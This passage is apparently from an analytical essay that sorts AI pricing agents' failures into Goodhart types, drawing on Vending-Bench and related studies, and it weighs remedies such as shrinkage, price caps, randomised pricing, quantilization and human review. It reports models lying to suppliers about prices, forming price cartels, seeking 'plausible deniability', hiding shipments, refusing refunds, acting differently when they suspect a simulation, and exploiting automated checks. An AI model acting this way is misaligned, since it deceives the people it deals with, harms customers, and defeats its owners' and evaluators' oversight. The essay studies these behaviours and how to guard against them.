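Agents also raise their balance by deceiving suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the reduced figures were its previous distributor's prices. It quoted 95 cents for a can of Coca-Cola that had cost about $1.20. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

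An agent that maximises its bank balance as instructed may not be an adversary of its owner, because it may have no separate aim. Manheim and Garrabrant would call it a cobra effect if the agent exploits a reward that its owner set up, but the simpler explanation is that the balance leaves out things a real owner cares about, such as honesty and repeat customers.

The adversarial label is more convincing if an agent does something it has reason to think its owner would forbid and tries to disguise it. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) provides some evidence of this. In one run, Claude Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs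 speculates that the model's limits depend on how easy a behaviour is to detect rather than how much harm it does, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, chance would still produce a gap this large in about one comparison in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but Andon Labs found that this did not fully explain the difference in cartel formation.

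These agents often recognise that they are in a simulation, which makes their conduct hard to interpret. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated, so it might treat real customers better. But Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it expected the simulation to punish collusion, and it might behave worse where it expected no punishment.

### Higher scores and worse conduct

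In its September 2026 results, Andon Labs did not find that the agents with the highest balances behaved worst. This suggests that gaming the measure does not come automatically with capability.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for, but did not collude |
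| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds, but did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Considered and rejected collusion about 30 times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

The best-performing model was also the most honest, but newer versions did not always behave better than older ones. GPT-6 Sol earned one and a half times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, and was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Opus 5.5 did not form cartels as Opus 5 had, and it earned less, though the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in Opus 5's average (about ±$2,100).

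Good conduct does not seem to be the main limit on a model's earnings. Opus 4.8 deceived its suppliers less than earlier Claude models and earned less, but mainly because it paid fraudulent suppliers, negotiated badly and often left its machine nearly empty. Models also have plenty of room to earn more by honest means. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, four times Astra's result.

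The oldest agents, by contrast, failed through ordinary errors that need no Goodhart label. In *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2025) found that every model had some runs that collapsed because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops. An agent has to keep a business running for months before it can gain much from gaming the score.

A trial with real money shows how the choice of score can mislead the people running a test. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three newer models each started five businesses with $1,000 per business, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. According to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2 had an average loss of $203, with 11 sales, and Gemini 4 Neon had an average loss of $256, with one sale. An agent that spent nothing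 would have beaten all three. Over 77 hours, profit mostly measured how little an agent spent, which is a more extreme version of the problem with short price tests.

In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated small businesses run by AI agents, and many of the businesses went bankrupt. They found that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses, and that the available ways to do so were often harmful. An owner who tests an agent only in a profitable shop could miss this.

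### What has changed since 2022

Researchers did not always expect agents to game their own measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial Goodhart out of its 2022 experiments because its models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". The study used a large automatic judge in place of human opinion and trained smaller judges to imitate it. It then selected answers that scored well with a small judge and checked them with the large one. When it picked the best of many answers, the large judge's score followed the formula

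d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers had moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants. The score rises until d reaches α/2β and then falls. The study attributes part of the gap between the two judges to regressional Goodhart, and the eventual fall mainly to extremal Goodhart.

The study also tested the effect of capability by comparing two models, one with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 6 billion. The larger model gave better answers, but the large judge's scores peaked at almost the same d for both, and the gap between the judges was nearly the same. Greater capability therefore did not make regressional and extremal failures noticeably worse. However, the study tried only these two sizes, and it warned that its formulas might no longer hold once models could manipulate the judge.

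Models can now plan and carry out deception, so their weakness is no longer a good reason to ignore adversarial effects. In its September 2026 trials, Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7 had written in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, whereas GPT-6 Astra never lied. Hiding a shipment from a supplier differs from manipulating a judge but takes similar planning. Such differences between models suggest that training matters as well as capability.

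### Sorting agents' tricks by type

The work by Belenky and colleagues offers a precedent for classifying such behaviour. It uses a collection of recorded attempts at programming tasks, in which agents tried to pass automatic checks without doing the work. The collection has 11 categories of exploit, and Belenky and colleagues give Goodhart types to four:

- **Extremal:** hollow implementations, which pass the check but do nothing useful (2,243 attempts), and faked output.
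- **Causal:** loopholes that satisfy the wording of a rule and defeat its purpose.
- **Adversarial:** reading the checking program to extract the expected answers.

Some of these labels are debatable. Faking the output changes the measure directly, which Manheim and Garrabrant would probably call metric manipulation, a causal failure. Belenky and colleagues call a failure extremal whenever optimising past some threshold makes the true result worse, which is broader than the original definition. Testers had told the agents to look for exploits, so the counts do not measure how often agents cheat unprompted.

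The categories still apply to pricing fairly well. Calling a price agreement "market stabilization" resembles exploiting a loophole, and an agent that studied how its owner calculates profit to inflate the figure would resemble one that reads the checking program. Belenky and colleagues argue that the types matter because each implies a different remedy. They leave labelling individual attempts to future work, so nobody yet knows whether people sorting the same attempts would agree.

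### Which failures shrink and which grow

It is plausible that more capable agents will correct for noise and confounding on their own, but will also search further into untested prices and find more loopholes. The evidence is much stronger for some of these four predictions than for others.

The supporting evidence on noise is indirect. Bichler and colleagues found that language models adapt faster than standard programs that learn only from their own profits, but this advantage largely disappears against programs that also use the rival's price. An agent can also learn quickly without recognising that its best-looking price did well partly by luck. A direct test would compare an agent's forecast for its chosen price with what that price then earned. Capable agents can ignore even clear evidence. Opus 4.8 kept the price of a Coke well above its competitors' after sales had stopped, and justified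 this as "premium positioning".

The vending simulations could test whether agents correct for confounding, but an agent's final bank balance does not show this. An agent that charges more in hot weather will see high prices and high sales together, as the hotel did. Since Andon Labs wrote the rules that determine sales, it could ask each agent how many sales a price rise would lose and compare the answer with the number those rules give. Until someone runs this test, the idea that capable agents correct for confounding on their own is a guess.

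Whether capable agents move further into untested prices seems to depend on how their owners use them. In the study by Bichler and colleagues, some agents repeatedly returned to the highest price allowed, while those working from summaries tried only a few prices above their usual range. The researchers had fixed the maximum in advance, so no agent could charge the equivalent of $400 for pasta sauce. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about extremal failures at prices nobody has tried.

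The evidence on loopholes is much stronger. Recent agents have invented quotes, refused refunds and organised cartels, which the first vending agents lacked the skill to do. But an owner cannot infer from an agent's ability alone whether it will use these tactics. GPT-6 Astra earned more than any other model in the September results without lying.

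## Does each variety need its own safeguard?

An owner who cannot predict how a pricing agent will fail can prepare a separate remedy for each type of Goodhart effect, or rely on general precautions that limit the damage from all of them. Garrabrant suggested separate remedies when he proposed the four types, and *Embedded Agency*, which he wrote with Abram Demski, develops several of these remedies. Neither work discusses prices, so the remedies need some adapting before they can be applied to pricing.

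### A remedy for each type

For regressional Goodhart, Garrabrant advises still choosing the option with the highest score, but expecting it to do worse than its score suggests. A seller can estimate how much worse by shrinkage or by testing the winning price again on new customers. The second test is informative because the luck that helped the price win is unlikely to recur.

Meta had repeated 167 of its experiments on new samples, so Mudd and colleagues could check whether shrinkage predicts the second result. Shrinkage with the same setting for all experiments reduced the average error by 12 per cent. Their own method, which shrinks unusually large effects less, reduced it by 21 per cent. That method would do worse in the shop with 20 candidate prices, because it allows for a few very large true effects and the shop has none. It would cut the winner's apparent lead from 21 to about 11,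 although the real lead averages only 4.

For extremal Goodhart, Garrabrant recommends aiming for a high score, but not one so high that it leads into unfamiliar territory. A seller can cap its price near the highest it has charged before, or raise prices in small steps. Suppose the seller with the bent demand line raises its price from 12 by 1 each week, and returns to the previous price if revenue falls. Revenue climbs from 1,680 to 1,755, 1,820 and 1,875, then drops to 1,600 at a price of 16. The seller then goes back to 15, the best price, after earning 275 less in the week at 16 than in the week before.

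Small steps help only if someone checks the results between them. A program that could raise prices by 50 per cent a week without checking sales could push a $4 jar of pasta sauce past $400 in 12 weeks. Sellers also need an alarm for unusual conditions. Uber's link with the transport control centre in New South Wales is one example.

Guarding against causal Goodhart requires knowing what would happen at a different price. The hotel can learn this by setting prices at random, but it must randomise its quiet nights separately. Suppose half its nights are busy and it charges €100 or €200 at random every night. At €200 it sells 90 rooms on busy nights and 20 on quiet ones, for an average of €11,000 a night. At €100 it sells 50 rooms on quiet nights and at most its full 100 on busy ones, so it averages no more than €7,500. The test would correctly show that €200 is the better single price, but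 a hotel that then charged €200 every night would earn €1,000 less on each quiet night than it would at €100.

To detect slower effects, a retailer could keep 5 per cent of its stores on the old prices for a year. If the new prices are 4 per cent more profitable, this comparison group costs about 0.2 per cent of profit.

Garrabrant thinks adversarial Goodhart is very difficult to avoid in theory, and that researchers understand very little about how to do it. He suggests keeping the proxy secret, but doubts this would work against a much more intelligent adversary. A company can also change what it rewards, as Uber did when it replaced surge multipliers on drivers' pay with the fixed amounts that Garg and Nazerzadeh analysed, or limit how much other people can influence the measure. If the software at Reagan National Airport had used the average number of drivers over the previous 20 minutes,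 a two-minute switch-off would have lowered the average by only a tenth.

### Choosing at random among good prices

A price ceiling works best when the owner knows roughly how high prices can go before they cause problems. Quantilization, which the MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, requires less knowledge. The owner specifies a trusted range of actions, such as prices that experienced managers have charged. The program ranks them by forecast and picks one at random from a top fraction, such as the top tenth.

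Suppose a hotel has 100 price plans that its managers have used before. The software forecasts that they will gain €10, €20 and so on up to €1,000. One of them would also cost €2,000 in lost future business, but nobody knows which. The worst case is that this plan has the best forecast:

| Method | Average forecast gain | Average result in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best forecast | €1,000 | −€1,000 |
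| Pick at random from the best 10 | €955 | €755 |
| Pick at random from all 100 | €505 | €485 |

*Embedded Agency* gives the general rule that if the average error across the trusted range is at most c, the average error when choosing from the top fraction f is at most c/f. Here c is €20 and f is 0.1, so the limit is €200, which is the difference between €955 and €755. If the harmful plan has a poor forecast instead, quantilization earns €45 less than picking the best.

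*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that an agent using a similar rule loses little over time if few of its options have misleading scores. Random choice helps because an optimiser tends to pick the options whose scores are too high. It would add nothing if the options with misleading scores were scattered by chance.

The experimental evidence is less encouraging. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested the method on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. One was a pinball game in which a fully optimising program trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. Quantilization did better than full optimisation in all three, but it clearly outperformed simple imitation of human players in only one and did somewhat worse in the other two. For a hotel, imitation would mean charging what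 the managers would have charged, and quantilization may not improve on that enough to be worth the trouble.

Pricing is also a repeated decision, and MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A hotel that drew a new plan from the best ten every night would have a 96 per cent chance of using the harmful one at least once in a month. The owner must also choose the trusted range and the fraction, and a smaller fraction will seem to improve results, perhaps until the program suddenly fails.

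### Each remedy on each example

If every type needs its own safeguard, each remedy should fix only its own example. The table applies four remedies to the four worked examples from the theory. The ceiling is the highest price previously charged, except in the drivers' example, where it is a limit on the surge fare.

| Remedy | 20 noisy prices | Bent demand line | Quiet night at the hotel | Drivers who log off |
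|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | Forecast falls from 121 to 104, same price | No effect: charges 20, earns 0 | No effect: charges €200, earns €4,000 | No effect: fare doubles |
| Price ceiling | No effect: forecast stays at 121 | Charges 12, earns 1,680 | No effect: the hotel has charged €200 before | Works if the fare cannot exceed 33 |
| Random prices | No effect: estimates are already right on average | Works if the test goes above 15 | Charges €100, earns €5,000 | No effect: riders' demand was not the problem |
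| Better incentives | No effect | No effect | No effect | Drivers stay online for a bonus of just over 3 a ride |

Shrinkage doesn't fix the hotel's error because the error is bias rather than noise. Even if the software shrank the estimated effect of price to zero, it would predict selling 50 rooms at €200 for €10,000 in revenue, so it would still raise the price.

The price ceiling of 12 is a good but imperfect remedy for the bent demand line. Revenue at the ceiling is 1,680, which is more than the 1,500 at a price of 10 or the zero at 20, but less than the 1,875 the seller could earn at 15.

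A fare ceiling can also remove the drivers' reason to log off. If the fare cannot go above 30, the 30 drivers who stay online collect 900 in total, less than the 1,000 that all 50 would have shared. So a remedy can work on more than one type of failure, although each is most useful for its own type. The examples also make the match between remedies and types look closer than it is in practice, because each example has only one cause and failures in real markets seldom do.

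Akarlar (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, tested two of the remedies in a more complicated setting, a simulated online shop that a language-model agent ran for 52 weeks. Customers' trust in the shop started at 0.70 and fell when prices rose sharply, and low trust reduced later demand. One version of the agent acted freely. Another had fixed limits, including a maximum price of $150 and a minimum margin of 15 per cent. A third had the same limits and a causal model, which predicted how each decision would affect profit and trust. All three had instructions to seek lasting profit and maintain trust.

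| Agent | Profit | Final trust |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | $1.34 million | 0.65 |
| Limits | $1.69 million | 0.68 |
| Limits and causal model | $1.89 million | 0.77 |

The limits mattered most when the instructions were bad. When told to expand sales volume, the unrestricted agent cut prices until it lost $99,000, while the agent with limits made $658,000. But when told to increase margins, the agent with limits still lost 10 per cent of its customers' trust. The limits prevented ruinous prices but not gradual damage. This fits the matching of safeguards to varieties, since limits are a remedy for extremal failures and the loss of trust was a causal one.

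This is weak evidence about real shops. Akarlar designed both the simulator and the agents. He also gives two different figures, 33 and 49 per cent, for the unrestricted agent's loss of trust under orders to raise margins. The simulator reports trust as an exact number every week, whereas a real shop may not notice a loss of trust for months.

### When remedies conflict

A fare cap protects customers from extreme prices but can leave more of them without a ride. Suppose 100 people want a ride at the normal fare, 60 cars are available, and the price elasticity is −0.5. If the app caps fares at 1.5 times the normal level, about 82 people still want a ride and 22 of them don't get one. Hall and colleagues report that waits reached 8 minutes when surge pricing failed on New Year's Eve, compared with an average of 2.6 minutes after the concert they studied. Castillo puts the total benefit of surge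 pricing at 2.15 per cent of fares, but that figure is a poor guide to the harm from a cap that applies on a few days a year.

A ceiling also keeps a seller from learning how customers respond to higher prices. The seller that never charges more than 12 is safe from the collapse at 20, but it gives up 195 a week because it never finds out that customers would accept 15. It could find out by trying random prices above 12, which is the causal remedy, but the ceiling, which is the extremal remedy, rules those prices out.

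Random prices can offend customers, as Instacart found. A hotel could reduce the offence by randomising prices between nights, so that everyone booking the same night sees the same price. The hotel would then learn more slowly, because each night provides only one observation, and guests who noticed the pattern might wait for a cheaper date.

Keeping a formula secret makes it harder to exploit but also harder to check, as with Uber's undisclosed cap in New South Wales. Secrecy can conflict with disclosure rules, such as the one American regulators have proposed for personal data. A company could perhaps reveal which data it uses while keeping the exact formula private, but drivers and customers who suspect unfair treatment may want the formula too.

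Limiting other people's influence also has a drawback. Averaging the number of available drivers over 20 minutes would defeat a two-minute switch-off, but it would also delay the response when a concert ends and drivers really are scarce.

Garrabrant also mentions, but does not recommend, defending against adversaries by choosing a very simple proxy and optimising it so hard that nobody else can influence the result. This is the opposite of his advice for extremal Goodhart, and he expects it would cause extremal failures.

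### Safeguards that need no diagnosis

Observers still disagree about which type of failure ruined Zillow Offers, and an owner watching a pricing program go wrong will usually know less than they do. Fixing one failure can also expose another, as when an accurate elasticity for groceries removes the only thing that was keeping the forecast price of pasta sauce down. These are good reasons to prefer safeguards that work whatever the cause:

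- The program has limited authority, for example over a few products or a narrow range of prices.
- Every change is easy to reverse.
- Unusual decisions go to a person.
- Someone tracks an outcome that the program does not optimise.

Some sellers already limit their software's authority. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) reports that Amazon's Seller Assistant can adjust prices with the seller's approval.

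Judging by the worked examples, such safeguards would probably catch many failures. If the seller with the bent demand line tries a price of 20 in one shop for a week, it sells none of the 100 units it expected to sell. The hotel fills 20 rooms on a quiet night instead of the 90 it expected. Both can go back to the old price without diagnosing the cause. The shop with 20 noisy prices might not notice that its winner earns 104 instead of 121, because a single test has a typical error of 10, but its choice was still reasonable.

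The drivers are harder to catch because the app's income rises when they log off. But the share of requests that end in a ride falls from 100 to 60 per cent, so a company that tracked this share would see the problem without knowing that the drivers had coordinated.

Human approval is the weakest of these safeguards when a program makes many small decisions. The grocery experiment used 389,890 random prices in 35 weeks, and reviewing each one for ten seconds would have taken about 31 hours a week. Approval can also become a formality, since hotel managers who changed a price usually copied the software's recommendation exactly.

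Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they all rely on the same sales records. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates how much bias a panel removes by averaging its members' judgments. If the members' individual biases have a correlation of ρ, then k members do the work of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, twelve members are worth about 1.1. Averaging still removes 71 per cent of the random noise, so the panel becomes more confident while staying almost as biased as one person. The model is about hiring and peer review, but a hotel that averaged twelve demand models fitted to the same confounded records would have a similar problem.

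A reviewer may also approve a harmful rule because it looks innocent. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, researchers asked language models to design pricing rules that would maximise their own profit. Most produced a version of tit-for-tat that starts with a high price and then responds to a competitor in kind. The more advanced models kept prices above those that people reached in the basic version of the same experiment. A shop owner reviewing such a rule could easily read "match your competitor" as a promise to compete.

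Some decisions cannot be reversed. Zillow could stop making offers, but it still owned thousands of houses. Ending its deep discounts would not necessarily bring back the customers the catalogue retailer had already lost.

An independent outcome stops being independent once someone optimises it. If an app pays managers a bonus for completed requests, they may hide the request button when cars are scarce. *Embedded Agency* describes a related problem in learning agents, where feedback about a situation comes only from that situation and a corrupted source can inflate its own score. An agent that writes its own sales reports for a shop has the same problem. Surveys or complaint records that the agent cannot edit are safer.

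General safeguards are better at limiting losses than at finding good prices. After a failed week at 20, the seller knows it should go back to 12, but not that it should try 15. The hotel knows €200 was wrong that night, but not on which nights it would be right. Working this out requires the remedy matched to each variety, so the classification is less useful to an owner who only wants to avoid disaster than to one who wants to keep improving prices.

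### The argument for a general limit

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues for a more basic safeguard, a limit on optimisation itself. The argument is about general-purpose AI and has four steps:

1. Training never produces a system that fully satisfies its objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and training algorithms find only approximate solutions.
2. The objective never fully captures what the developers want.
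3. If the gap between the two has a heavier tail than the goal, strong optimisation can eventually make the result worse, as El-Mhamdi and his co-authors showed.
4. Developers can't express their goal as a formula, so they can't calculate where this turning point lies.

The paper concludes that developers should stop training early or restrict the size of the model, to leave a safety margin.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. The mathematical results cover particular families of distributions, and the paper calls harmful optimisation a plausible default for general-purpose AI without measuring the tails. In the shop with normal errors, searching 200 prices instead of 20 still earns slightly more, so harm is not the default there. The paper also predicts that very capable systems will resist correction, which would make trial and error too dangerous, but a seller who tests a higher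 price can usually change it back.

The fourth step concerns locating the turning point in advance. A seller that raises its price by 1 a week cannot calculate that point, but it finds out at 16 and loses only 275. The argument for locating it in advance is more convincing for goodwill, since customers may decide to leave long before the sales figures show it.

Limiting the software's capability would also leave some pricing failures possible, because simple arithmetic can cause them. Extending a straight demand line to a price of 20 takes only a short calculation, and the booksellers' programs reached $23 million by multiplication. For pricing, it makes more sense to restrict the prices a program can choose than to limit how well it can search.

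### What an agent can do for itself

Capable agents already apply some of these remedies unprompted. In the simulated marketplace of *Business Arena* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a repricing program that kept a minimum margin of 15 per cent and undercut competitors only when enough profit remained. GPT-5.5 stopped its own script after noticing that it was failing, then sold off slow-moving stock, restored profitable prices and paused its advertising.

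An agent has good reason to do this, because selling at a loss lowers the score it is trying to raise. It has similar reason to use shrinkage, to separate busy nights from quiet ones and to retreat from a price at which nobody buys. All of these bring its forecast closer to the revenue it will earn.

They do nothing to narrow the second gap, between revenue and what the owner wants. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers repeatedly rewrote pricing agents' instructions to increase profit. The rewritten instructions included "cliff detection and rollback", which resembles the small steps that protect a seller from a bend in demand. The agents still settled into stable collusion. Guarding against sudden drops in profit did not protect customers from high prices or the owner from a lawsuit.

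Problems an agent can handle and problems its owner must handle can therefore belong to the same type. Among extremal cases, avoiding the bent demand line helps an agent maximise revenue, but lowering fares during a siege does not. Among causal cases, the agent's objective gives it reason to predict whether a higher price will empty the hotel tonight, but not whether a discount will annoy regular customers next year. Regressional errors are mostly safe to leave to the agent. Adversarial errors depend on who the adversary is. An agent will try to stop customers from tricking it into giving away stock, but it won't stop tricking its own suppliers unless it is made to.

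Owners or regulators must therefore impose any safeguard that lowers the agent's score, such as emergency caps, honest refunds and bans on collusion. They must also impose limits on the information an agent receives. The agents that Bichler and colleagues restricted to summaries of past prices competed harder, so an agent seeking profit would not adopt that restriction itself.

Limits on optimisation also need to be enforced from outside the agent. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizing agent has no particular reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds another agent. An agent that can rewrite its own pricing program, as GPT-5.5 did, could drop the random choice and pick the best forecast instead.

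Akarlar's limits show how to prevent this. The language model proposes a price, and a separate program changes any proposal that breaks a rule, for example by reducing a 60 per cent increase to 50 per cent. Akarlar used a model checker, a tool that explores every state a program can reach, and found no violations in 174 million states. The check covered only four sizes of price change and did not test whether the rules were the right ones.

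Even the agent with the causal model, which could predict that a higher price would raise profit and reduce trust, needed its owner to decide how much trust to give up for the money. Akarlar therefore added a number that converts trust into dollars, and tried values from $50,000 to $300,000. A hotel owner would have to choose a similar number to weigh a record week against the loss of regular guests.
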